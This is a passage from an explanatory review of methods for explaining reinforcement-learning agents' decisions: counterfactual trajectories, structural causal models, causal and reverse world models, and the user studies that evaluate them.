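This resembles Q-learning, except that r_c includes only the reward from source c and the formula uses its absolute value. One predictor might cover the stairs and another the goal. To explain a decision, the program simulates the agent's path and the user's alternative, averages each predictor's values along both, and fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

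Because the formula takes a maximum, the stairs predictor measures how soon the agent could reach the stairs if every later action led towards them, rather than how likely it is to fall. In the main experiment γ was 0.5, so an obstacle's influence halved with each extra step. "Feels safer" therefore means roughly that the path stays further from the danger.

In that experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down. In the first round, whichever direction a participant chose, the program made an object on that side dangerous so that the prediction was wrong. The participant then saw the correct answer, usually with an explanation, and the same object stayed dangerous for two more rounds.

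| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential (21 people) | 18 (86%) |
| Average action value of each path (21 people) | 14 (67%) |
| Heatmap of action values (19 people) | 12 (63%) |
| None (20 people) | 11 (55%) |

Experiential explanations differed significantly only from no explanation, so the study does not establish that they work better than the other two kinds. Their text also named the dangerous object, for example "the dangerous blue obstacles", while the heatmap and averages did not. That advantage is unrelated to comparing trajectories, and a plain warning about blue obstacles might have worked just as well. Participants rated experiential explanations highest on every quality except trust.

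The predictors also don't fully match the agent. When the researchers combined them to choose an action, the predictors agreed with the agent 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. Alabdulkarim and colleagues then used 15 predictors in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, for such things as collecting wood and losing health. The predictors' combined values differed from the agent's by about 3% on average over nine runs, but no users took part in this test.

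### Replaying the same luck

All these comparisons are harder when the environment involves chance. Suppose the agent at C chooses right but slips down and lands safely beside the goal. Would it also have been safe if it had chosen up?

A fresh simulation would send the agent left, up or into the hole on the right, with a probability of one third each. This shows what usually happens when an agent at C chooses up, but not what would have happened on that occasion with the same slip. If an explainer runs a new simulation for each action, one trajectory may look better only by chance.

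A fair comparison keeps the hidden circumstances the same in both branches. These include random events, such as a slip, and unrecorded facts, such as a patient's undiagnosed illness or what the driver behind was about to do. COViz restores the saved simulation before it runs the second branch, but the paper does not specify whether the other cars then make the same random choices.

To hold luck fixed, researchers use a *structural causal model*. It writes the next state as s′ = f(s, a, u), where u is the hidden randomness and f is a fixed rule. All the chance is in u, so anyone who knows u can work out the result of every action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, follow three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

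1. *Infer the hidden randomness.* The agent chose right and moved down. Which values of u would have produced this?
2. *Change the action.* Replace right with up, and leave u alone.
3. *Predict.* Apply f to the new action and the old u.

The answer depends on f, and more than one f fits the lake. Slips might be relative to the chosen direction, so an agent that heads right but moves down has slipped to its own right-hand side. If it had headed up, the same slip would have taken it right, into the hole.

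Alternatively, the ice might push the agent in the same compass direction whichever action it chooses, as long as the action allows that direction. Right and up both allow a move up or a move right, so in those cases the result is the same for either action. Only right allows a move down and only up allows a move left, so those two results correspond. If the agent chose right and moved down, it would have moved left and been safe had it chosen up.

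Both models give every landing place a probability of one third. A million recorded crossings would fit them equally well, since each slip shows the result of only one action. Someone who has the simulator can save the random number and reuse it with a different action, but if only records are available, they have to assume which model is right.

### Choosing an answer by assumption

Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. A different action could have changed the outcome only if it made the new outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. This seems reasonable, and it rules out the first model of the ice. Suppose the agent chose right and went straight into the hole. According to that model, choosing up would have taken it straight up. But choosing up instead of right doesn't change the probability of landing in either the hole or the cell above,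 so this change of outcome would violate counterfactual stability.

They then offer a model that satisfies the condition, called *Gumbel-max*. It gives each possible next state a random score g(s′), drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the state with the highest total:

s′ = the state that maximises log p(s′ | s, a) + g(s′)

This reproduces any set of transition probabilities. The scores are the hidden randomness, and they stay the same when the action changes. A program can infer them by drawing sets of scores at random and discarding every set that doesn't produce the observed result.

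On the lake, the three possible results of a move are equally likely, so the one with the highest score happens. The agent chose right and landed below, so "below" scored higher than "above" and "hole". "Left" was not a possible result of that move, so its score could be anything. Eight of the 24 rankings of the four scores fit these facts. If the agent had chosen up, it would have landed left in four of those eight, above in two and in the hole in two.

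| Model of the slip | Left | Above | Hole | Chance of then reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh simulation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 45% |
| Relative to the chosen direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| By compass direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Gumbel-max | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 54% |

The last column assumes perfect play after the slip. For these two actions, the compass model is also stable but gives a different answer from Gumbel-max, so stability alone doesn't determine the answer. The stability assumption may also be false. For example, a robot with a worn wheel would always veer to the same side of its own heading, and the first model would then be correct.

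*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In one of its examples, an observed event provides no information about which of two other outcomes would have been more likely, yet Gumbel-max raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. The paper calculates lower and upper bounds instead of a single probability. If we assume nothing beyond the transition probabilities, the bounds for the hole on our lake are 0 and 1, as the second and third rows of the table show. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the transition probabilities are known only within a range.

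Oberst and Sontag used Gumbel-max to examine a policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients under a near-optimal treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy was much worse than the old one, but it scored better under two standard evaluation methods, and the counterfactual estimate of its performance was equally high.

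Its advantage was that it identified cases worth examining. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, which the researchers examined, the counterfactual trajectories matched the patient's real record until the treatments differed. The new policy then stopped all treatment, and the model predicted a quick discharge. The full record showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at the time, which the model missed because it had no glucose data. Counterfactual trajectories can therefore help a reviewer spot a bad policy even when their predictions are wrong, provided that the reviewer has information the model lacks.

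### Finding a better sequence of actions

A user may not have a particular alternative in mind and may simply want to know what would have prevented a bad result. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best past sequence that changes at most k actions. They use Gumbel-max to work out P, the probability of each next state given what really happened at that step. Then they calculate h(s, r, c), the highest expected reward over the last r steps from state s with c changes still available. It is the larger of two amounts:

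- keep the real action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action a′: R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, and each sum covers all possible next states. The calculation works backwards from the last step, so it finds the best plan without trying every sequence.

The decision-maker can also be a person. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who had received therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of a weekly session. For most patients, changing the themes of three sessions would have made little difference, and the expected improvement exceeded 3% for only 20% of them. For one patient, it was 9.5%. The method suggested replacing some of this patient's sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active,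 starting when the patient's condition began to worsen. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial considered this sensible.

This gives the suggestion some support, but nobody can check whether the patient would have improved. The model's only information about a patient is the severity score, and a therapist may have chosen a theme for reasons that the score doesn't capture, much like the missing glucose levels. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on Gumbel-max. They did not show the explanations to the therapists.

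*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) avoids this dependence by assuming access to the environment, so that a failure can be rerun with the same random events. It searches over the last few actions before the failure, which a user can define as, for example, a crash or driving too fast. Looking back rules out advice the agent could not have followed, such as moving into a lane another vehicle was blocking.

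ACTER calls a sequence of actions *valid* if it would have avoided the failure under the random events that actually occurred. It also estimates how often the sequence would succeed under other random events. On the lake, suppose that slips are relative to the chosen direction, and that the agent at C chooses down but slips to the right, into the hole. With the same slip, choosing up would have moved it left, so up is valid. But choosing up at C leads into the hole one time in three. Left is also valid and never leads straight into the hole, so it is better advice for next time. A method that only replayed the original slip would rate the two actions equally.

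The other three criteria favour sequences that differ little from the original, change few actions, and make their changes late. When actions come from a fixed list, the first two of these are equivalent, because ACTER measures difference as the share of actions changed. They differ when actions are continuous, such as how hard to brake, because braking slightly harder five times is a small difference but counts as five changes. An evolutionary search looks for sequences that balance all five criteria and returns several, so one user can choose to slow down and another to change lanes.

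### Changing the policy

The alternative can also be a whole policy. COUNTERPOL, from Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, looks for the smallest change that would make an agent perform at a chosen level. It minimises this sum:

|J(π) − R_target| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the policy's average total reward, R_target is the desired level, and π₀ is the original policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and k sets how much that difference counts. On the frozen lake, if only the arrow at C is wrong, the explanation would be to turn that arrow from down to left. But COUNTERPOL needs policies that choose actions probabilistically, because with fixed arrows, KL becomes infinite as soon as one arrow turns.

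The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a policy that scored about 236 needed around 10 updates to reach a target of 250 and around 300 updates to reach 450. In another test, an agent that had learned to land a spacecraft descended slowly at first, then dropped fast and landed near the right-hand flag. The version with a higher target descended evenly and landed further to the left, between the flags. The version with a lower target went into free fall and landed outside them. Comparing the three could show a viewer what separates a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one, but no user study tested whether people can spot the difference.

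The claim that the method finds the *smallest* change also needs qualifying. To reach distant targets, the program regularly replaces π₀ with the latest version of the policy, so it no longer measures the distance from the original. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the target is the highest possible reward, their method is equivalent to a standard way of training agents, which makes the "explanation" simply a better-trained agent.

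Total reward is also an imprecise way to describe what a user wants to change. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that works well but plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. No single choice of the song is a mistake, so only the pattern needs explaining. The paper defines a *behaviour measure*, m(π), as any number calculated from a policy that shows how strongly the policy exhibits some behaviour. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that the car does not slow down when it is close behind another vehicle.

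Rachum and colleagues propose replacing J(π) in COUNTERPOL with m(π), and the target reward with a target level of the behaviour. The result might show that the agent would have to slow down more often when the car ahead is near in order to tailgate less, but could otherwise drive as before. This would take less computation than the original COUNTERPOL, because m(π) depends only on action probabilities and requires no simulated driving. They have not implemented it.

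However, a measure that ignores consequences can miss them. The researchers built a collision measure from six hand-picked situations in which turning or speeding up had led to a crash. A policy could score zero on all six and still crash in a different one. They point out a similar problem with overtaking. A measure that checks whether a car pulls out 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead will give a low score to an agent that overtakes just as often but waits until the gap is 10 metres.

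## How can a learned model of the environment explain an agent's choice?

COViz, which shows a car's actual and alternative paths in one video, needs a simulated highway that a program can save and run again. Real environments rarely allow this, but a learned world model can replace the simulator. An explainer can follow an alternative for many steps by feeding each prediction back into the model, without acting in the real world.

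Some users also want to know what the agent itself expected. A world model can provide evidence of that only if the agent used it.

### Whose prediction is it?

Suppose a delivery robot takes the long way around a building, and a world model predicts that a crowd would have blocked the short way. If the robot used this prediction to choose its route, the crowd is part of the reason for the detour. But if an engineer trained the model on the robot's logs a week later, the robot may have taken the detour for some other reason, even though the prediction may be just as accurate.

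The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two ways an agent can use a learned model of its environment. It can plan by comparing imagined futures before it acts, as the game-playing program MuZero does. It can also train on imagined experience, as DreamerV3 does, and learn a policy that doesn't compare futures when it acts.

| Who uses the model | What a prediction is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The agent, to plan its actions | what the agent expected when it chose |
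| The agent, to practise during training | what kind of experience shaped its policy |
| Only the explainer | how the environment behaves |

A model that the agent never uses, either to act or to learn, is not the agent's own and belongs in the last row, even if it was trained alongside the agent.

Even an agent's own model may be hard to interpret. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and the agent's likely moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the training so that they could turn the model's internal states back into pictures. Across two board games and three Atari games, they found that the model learned better internal states for the board games.

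### From an action to its reward

Predicting the next state shows what an action does, but not why that would be worth doing. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, connect actions to rewards with an *action influence model*, a graph of causes and effects in which every arrow belongs to an action. Their agent plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. This is part of its graph:

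```
build supply depot --> supply depots --+

+-- train --> units -- attack --> destroyed units
build barracks ------> barracks -------+                                 and buildings
```

The researchers specify the arrows by hand. As the agent trains, a program learns the equations that go with them, such as how the number of units after "train" depends on the numbers of depots and barracks. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

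To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. It reports the first and last links of this chain and leaves out the middle. "Why not build barracks?" takes three steps:

1. The program reads the current state, which has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units.
2. It uses the equations to work out a state in which building barracks would be the right choice. In the paper's example, that state has three depots.
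3. It compares the two states and reports the difference. Here, the answer is that the agent prefers to build a depot because it needs more depots, and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The agent never uses this graph, and the program does not use the agent's action values. The chain for "build supply depot" is always the same, so the program would give the same reason whether the agent built one by mistake or at the right moment. The equations also skip the first of Pearl's three steps, inferring the unobserved factors in the particular case, so they describe what usually happens.

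Madumal and colleagues checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming that it would choose the action with the largest predicted effect. The predictions were right 91% to 95% of the time in StarCraft, depending on the type of equation, but only 56% to 86% of the time in five other environments.

### What viewers learned about the StarCraft agent

The researchers divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. One group received the causal explanations, and a second received a more detailed version. A third was told only which variable an action was likely to increase, and a fourth received no explanations. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and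 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given relevant-variable explanations or no explanations. The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. Anyone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the researchers also recalculated the scores with no points for that answer. The causal group then got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with about 4.2 for the group without explanations.

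Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. They rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not for how well they felt they understood the agent. The causal explanations rated significantly higher than no explanation only for sufficient detail.

The trust questionnaire measured how confident people were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. There were no significant differences between groups on any of the four measures. The paper's abstract overstates this result by including trust among the measures on which causal explanations "perform better".

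Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that this agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, an explanation that raised trust would have misled people. The study can't settle this because it did not compare people's trust with how well the agent played.

### Finding the arrows in the data

Drawing the graph by hand requires someone who already knows how the environment works. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph from recorded experience instead.

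1. They describe each state with named variables, such as money and the number of barracks.
2. For every variable now and every variable one step later, a statistical test checks whether the first still helps to predict the second when all the other current variables and the action are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow between them. The agent's action goes through the same test.
3. A small neural network learns to predict each later variable using only the variables with arrows to it. It gives each of these a weight that depends on the action, and the program ignores those with low weights. The result is a separate graph for each action, much like an action influence model.
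4. To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely next few steps, with the agent's policy choosing every action after the first. It joins the graphs for these steps and keeps only the paths that lead to a reward. The first action can be the agent's own or an alternative that the user suggests.

In one StarCraft task, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible. The program correctly found that barracks require a supply depot, that barracks produce marines, and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. Chained together, these links explain why the agent builds depots even though depots earn no reward themselves.

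Yu and colleagues also built an environment with misleading correlations to test whether their method finds the right dependencies. The method classified 99.3% of possible dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when they learned a separate graph for each action from the start and 90.0% when they relied on the networks' weights alone.

The model is also accurate enough to train an agent. Across four tasks, agents trained in this model performed about as well as those trained in ordinary models, which use every variable to predict every other and are hard to read. In two tasks, agents trained in this model learned much faster than agents without a model, and in the marine task they reached a higher score.

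In the marine task, the model that supplied the explanation also helped train the policy, so its predictions are some evidence of what the agent learned from. In another task, landing a spacecraft with continuous engine controls, the researchers fitted a model to 150,000 steps from a policy that had already been trained. They found no arrows leading to the variable for whether the craft had come to rest, and concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the agent. But they acknowledge that the recordings contained too few examples for the model to learn what causes resting, so the missing arrows may reflect a gap in the data rather than what the policy values.

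Yu and colleagues did not test whether the chains help users. Their method also requires someone to choose the variables. The original StarCraft interface provides hundreds, too many for the method, so they reduced them to six.

### The step that the user missed

A complete chain can contain much that the user already knows. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that takes a dirty shirt out of the washing machine. The explanation "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" doesn't help the owner, who needs to know that soaking the shirt first will loosen the dirt. The paper's method looks for the first important step missing from the user's own idea of the plan.

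The program uses a recurrent neural network, a type of network designed for sequences, to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then simulates the agent making a few random moves from a state and following its policy from there. The state's *importance* is the share of these simulations in which the agent has to pass through that state again to reach the goal. A doorway on the only route to the goal is therefore more important than a spot in the middle of an open room. The program treats the last state before importance falls below average as a subgoal.

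Next, the program simulates the sequence of actions that the user had in mind. The explanation is the first subgoal that this sequence fails to reach. In the test environment, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. For a user who was wrong about where the door was, the explanation was the subgoal of going through the door.

This measure of importance works badly when the agent can't turn back. Choosing the right motorway exit is very important, but a car that randomly drives past it will not return, so the exit gets a low score.

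Sixty people rated the explanations. They preferred the subgoals to randomly chosen steps and found them more succinct than a list of every step. When the explanation concerned only the agent's next action, ratings for understanding the reason averaged over 4 out of 5. But the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the agent must pick up the key and then go through the door, so participants already knew much of the reason. The study relied on ratings and did not check whether people's predictions were correct.

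The agent was a form of Q-learner that chose its actions without the recurrent network. The network learned at the same time as the agent but was part of the explainer.

### Looking for expectations inside the agent

Many agents have no world model, and Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's expectations cannot, in general, be reconstructed from its action values. For example, an agent may come to a fork where each branch ends in a choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Reaching the fork is worth 2 whichever branch the agent plans to take, so we cannot tell from this value where it expects to go.

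Their solution is to record more during training. Alongside each action value, the agent keeps a *belief map*, H(s, a), which counts how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. The update rule is the one for Q-learning, with a visit in place of the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in s′. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results always gives exactly Q(s, a). On the frozen lake, ignoring the discount, a perfect player's map for moving left at C would show a 76% chance of ending at the goal and a 24% chance of ending in a hole, and which holes those could be.

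A belief map records what the agent learned to expect, which can differ from what will happen. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going over 21, as its belief map showed. A simulation of the real game would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have shown the true odds.

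The map matches the action values exactly only when they are stored in a table. For neural networks the map is approximate, and the researchers warn that it could misrepresent an agent's intention. They tested the method on three simple tasks but not with users.

A belief map also has to be part of the training from the start. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) instead examine an agent after training. Their agent plays Crafter and has a second network, the critic, that estimates the total future reward from each state. The critic helps to train the policy but does not choose the actions. They change one part of a state, such as removing a diamond, draw the altered scene, and see how the critic's estimate changes. They decide in advance how the estimates for the different versions should rank if the critic has learned the rules of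 the game.

| Expected result | States where the critic agreed |
|---|---|
| A diamond plus an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 95.6% of 3,483 |
| Iron plus a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 87.7% of 6,567 |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.3% of 1,883 |
| Visible water adds the most value when health and water are both low | 82.3% of 9,473 |
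| A visible cow adds the most value when health and food are both low | 83.2% of 9,692 |

An agent needs the iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and a critic that ranked the four versions at random would pass the first test only a quarter of the time. The critic's estimate therefore depends on the combination of pickaxe and diamond, not just on the diamond. But all the states in that test came from the moment before the agent collected a diamond. A critic could pass by recognising a scene that usually comes before a reward, without having learned a rule that applies elsewhere.

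The method also suggests that the critic takes a shortcut, using the agent's possessions to judge how many rewards are left. Each achievement earns its main reward only once, and giving the agent the items it would own late in a game lowered the critic's value estimate in 89% of 10,000 pairs of early and late scenes. This shortcut can outweigh the game's rules in the critic's estimates. A wooden pickaxe makes it possible to collect stone, yet the critic usually valued a scene with stone less when the agent had the pickaxe.

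In 69% of games, the agent walked into lava, which ended the game without a penalty. Losing a unit of health subtracts 0.1 points and regaining it adds 0.1, but the later gain is discounted, so an agent with few achievements left can expect a small loss from playing on. The critic's estimate of future reward was negative in 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. When the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, this behaviour stopped, and the agent collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

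Naderi and colleagues call what they found an implicit world model, but the critic produces only one number and never predicts a next state. Their method can show which features matter to that number, but it cannot recover the future the agent expects, the limit Yau and colleagues proved. The evidence comes from one game and one type of agent, trained with one random seed, plus the version retrained with the penalty.

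### Fluent and false

Suppose an explainer trains a neural network on recordings of the agent that always chooses down at C on the frozen lake. The recordings never show what happens after moving left at C, but the network will still make a prediction. It might predict the same landing places for left as for down, including the hole. The explainer would then report that left is no safer, which is false, and users couldn't tell from the explanation that it was a guess.

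MuZero plans with a learned model that can also be inaccurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards predicted by the model with the real ones in three games, using 20 or 30 trained agents for each. Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead. Errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. MuZero still plays well partly because its policy steers the search towards actions that the model predicts accurately. A "why not" question asks about an action that the agent rejected, so the model's predictions may be less accurate. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's planning can correct errors in its model, but an explanation that shows a user one imagined future doesn't include this correction.

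Even a model that accurately predicts the agent's normal behaviour may be unable to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a hidden coin. At each step, the agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, then gets an unreliable reading of it. This agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row. A model with five states can predict everything that the agent and coin will do together. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each extra reading of the same coin adds evidence. The five-state model would therefore be perfect on every recording of this agent, but it could not predict what would happen if the agent left the coin alone ten times in a row.

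Yu and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in StarCraft. When they used only the networks' weights, without the statistical tests, one explanation was that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time. The number does grow, but only because the agent builds depots. Even with the tests, the program found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although workers collect the money. The agent had built too few workers for the program to detect the link.

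If only the explainer used the model, that missing link would just be an error. But this agent trained in the model, where extra workers would have brought in no extra money, so the error may partly explain why it built so few. An explanation that included the error would therefore be informative about the agent, even though it would misdescribe the game.

Better training may reduce such errors. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) trains a model on alternative sequences of actions so that their predicted consequences stay distinct, although distinct predictions can still be wrong. An explainer can check the model's answer directly by comparing it with what happens after the action the user asked about. This requires a simulator or someone willing to take that action. Without either, the explainer can only report how much of the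 model's training data involved similar actions.

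## What world would have made the agent do what the user wanted?

A user who can't retrain a robot may still be able to change what it does by changing its surroundings. If the robot responds to the colour of a pallet, for example, the user can swap the pallet. This user may want to know how to get a different action next time, rather than what would have happened had the robot acted differently this time. Singh and colleagues therefore generate a picture of what the agent's surroundings should have looked like for it to choose the action the user wanted. They use a *reverse world model*, which learns to predict the earlier state from the action taken and the state that followed.

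### Why predicting forwards is not enough

Suppose an agent in state s does something other than action b, which the user wanted. A forward world model can predict s′, the state that would have followed b. The user can often guess this already, since it is probably why they wanted b. What they lack is x, an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen b. A forward model can't produce x, because it needs the earlier state as an input. The method therefore has three steps:

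1. The forward model takes s and b and predicts s′.
2. The reverse model takes s′ and b and predicts x.
3. A decoder turns x into a picture, which the user compares with the real situation.

Several earlier states can lead to the same later one. In the frozen lake without slipping, an agent that has just moved left and is now in the starting corner may have come from the cell on the right, or may have already been in the corner and pushed against the edge. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used a backward model to train agents rather than to explain them, also points out that even when every action has only one possible result, there may be no model that gives a single answer and predicts the past accurately. A reverse model therefore has to give each possible past a probability.

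### Inside DreamerV3

Singh and colleagues added their reverse model to an agent called DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. It consists of a six-part world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward.

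| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous h, z and action | h, a summary of the agent's history |
| Encoder | h and the current image | z, a compact code for the image |
| Dynamics predictor | h | a prediction of z made without the image |
| Decoder | h and z | a redrawn image |
| Reward predictor | h and z | the reward |
| Continue predictor | h and z | whether the attempt continues |

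Training adjusts these parts toward three goals. The outputs of the decoder, reward predictor and continue predictor should match what really happened. The dynamics predictor should produce the same code as the encoder. The encoder should produce codes that are easy to predict, but this goal has a tenth of the weight of each of the others.

Once the dynamics predictor works, the world model can run without images. It predicts z, the actor chooses an action, the sequence model updates h, and the cycle repeats. The actor practises in imagined sequences of 15 steps that start from recorded situations, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after the sequence ends. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action directly from h and z.

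The decoder makes this design convenient for explanation because people can see what the model predicts. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames of a maze and a list of actions, and it generated the next 45 frames. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents a later version, Dreamer 4, which lets a person play inside the model's simulation of Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. A user could explore many alternative actions that way, but every simulation would still run forwards.

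### Running the recording backwards

DreamerV3 stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on short sequences drawn from it. The reverse model uses the same sequences, but the program first removes the rewards and the markers that show whether the attempt continued. It then reverses the order of the images and shifts the actions so that each image is paired with the action that led to it rather than the one that followed it.

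```
Recorded:  image 1 -- up ----> image 2 -- left --> image 3
Reversed:  image 3 -- left --> image 2 -- up ----> image 1
```

Without the shift, the program would pair image 2 with "left", and the model would learn to connect each image with the wrong action. The rest of the training is much the same as for the forward model, except that the only outputs to match are images. Each model has 25 million parameters.

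Singh and colleagues argue that a model trained alongside the agent on the same data can reveal expectations of the agent that would be hard for an outside explainer to reconstruct. The shared data do tie the model's pictures to the agent's experience, but the actor trains only in the forward model, so the reverse model's predictions are not the agent's own.

A reverse model also can't tell which of two earlier states occurred if both lead to identical later states. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) addresses this problem in a world model built for better predictions rather than explanations. It trains a similar backward component, called "lookback", which pushes the encoder to keep the information needed to tell earlier states apart.

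### Coffee made with lava

To test the pictures on people, Singh and colleagues built a kitchen in the game Crafter and trained agents to make coffee. The recipes called for ingredients such as lava or milk straight from a cow, and one might require a stove and another a microwave. This stopped participants from relying on what they knew about coffee.

The researchers trained four agents, each in its own unchanging world of 15 by 15 cells. They altered each world in one way the agent had never experienced and recorded the agent failing to complete the recipe. They recruited 70 people online and assigned them at random to two groups. Everyone watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, with each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent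 would have needed to see to act correctly, while the other 33 did not.

Participants identified what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.03% | 3.03% |
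| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The explanation group did significantly better in every scenario. The p-values are one-sided, so they test only for an improvement, but the differences would remain significant if the values were doubled. The overall test treats 280 answers as independent although each person gave four, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

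The first scenario is the most like the pallet, because the agent depended on something irrelevant to the task. It was also the hardest, perhaps because people looked first at the objects the recipe needed. Only one person in 33 found the cause without an explanation. The pictures helped here too, but only 10 of the 37 people who saw them found the cause.

The explanation group was more satisfied with the error reports (p ≈ 0.0036) and reported a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Despite having extra pictures to look at, they took about as long per scenario as the other group (an average of 3.55 minutes compared with 3.68, not a significant difference).

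They also reported more trust on a standard questionnaire (p ≈ 0.034). The paper does not name the test used. If it was one-sided, like the tests for accuracy and time, a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants had also just watched four agents fail, so it is unclear why they would trust those agents more.

They may have been rating the error report instead. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock-ups of AI tools. The interviewees did not distinguish between the algorithm, its explanations and the rest of the interface, and called all of it "the system".

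### A picture of the kitchen before

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted their agents, training them so narrowly that small changes would make them fail. They needed agents that would fail in a simple environment, and they point out that any agent can fail in a complicated one. But this choice affects what the study can show about the reverse model.

Each reverse model had trained on only one unchanging world, so its pictures showed roughly what that world looked like before the researchers altered it. The other group saw only the altered world. A picture of the original world would help people identify what had changed, whether or not a neural network produced it.

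A third group could have seen ordinary frames recorded during training. In the Space Invaders study by Olson and colleagues, real screens did not help people because close matches were rare. Close matches should be easy to find in a world where every object stays in the same place. Without this third group, the reverse world model study supports the idea that people diagnose failures better when they can see the surroundings an agent trained in, but it doesn't show that they need a reverse world model for this.

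An earlier experiment, in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), partly addressed this problem by having every participant watch the robot complete its task three times before seeing it fail, so even those who received no explanation knew how the robot normally behaved.

A reverse model would be more useful for an agent trained in thousands of different kitchens. There would be no single "before" picture, so the model would have to infer which kitchen suited the action the user wanted. That would test the method much better, but it would also make the next problem serious.

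### The likeliest past may be the wrong answer

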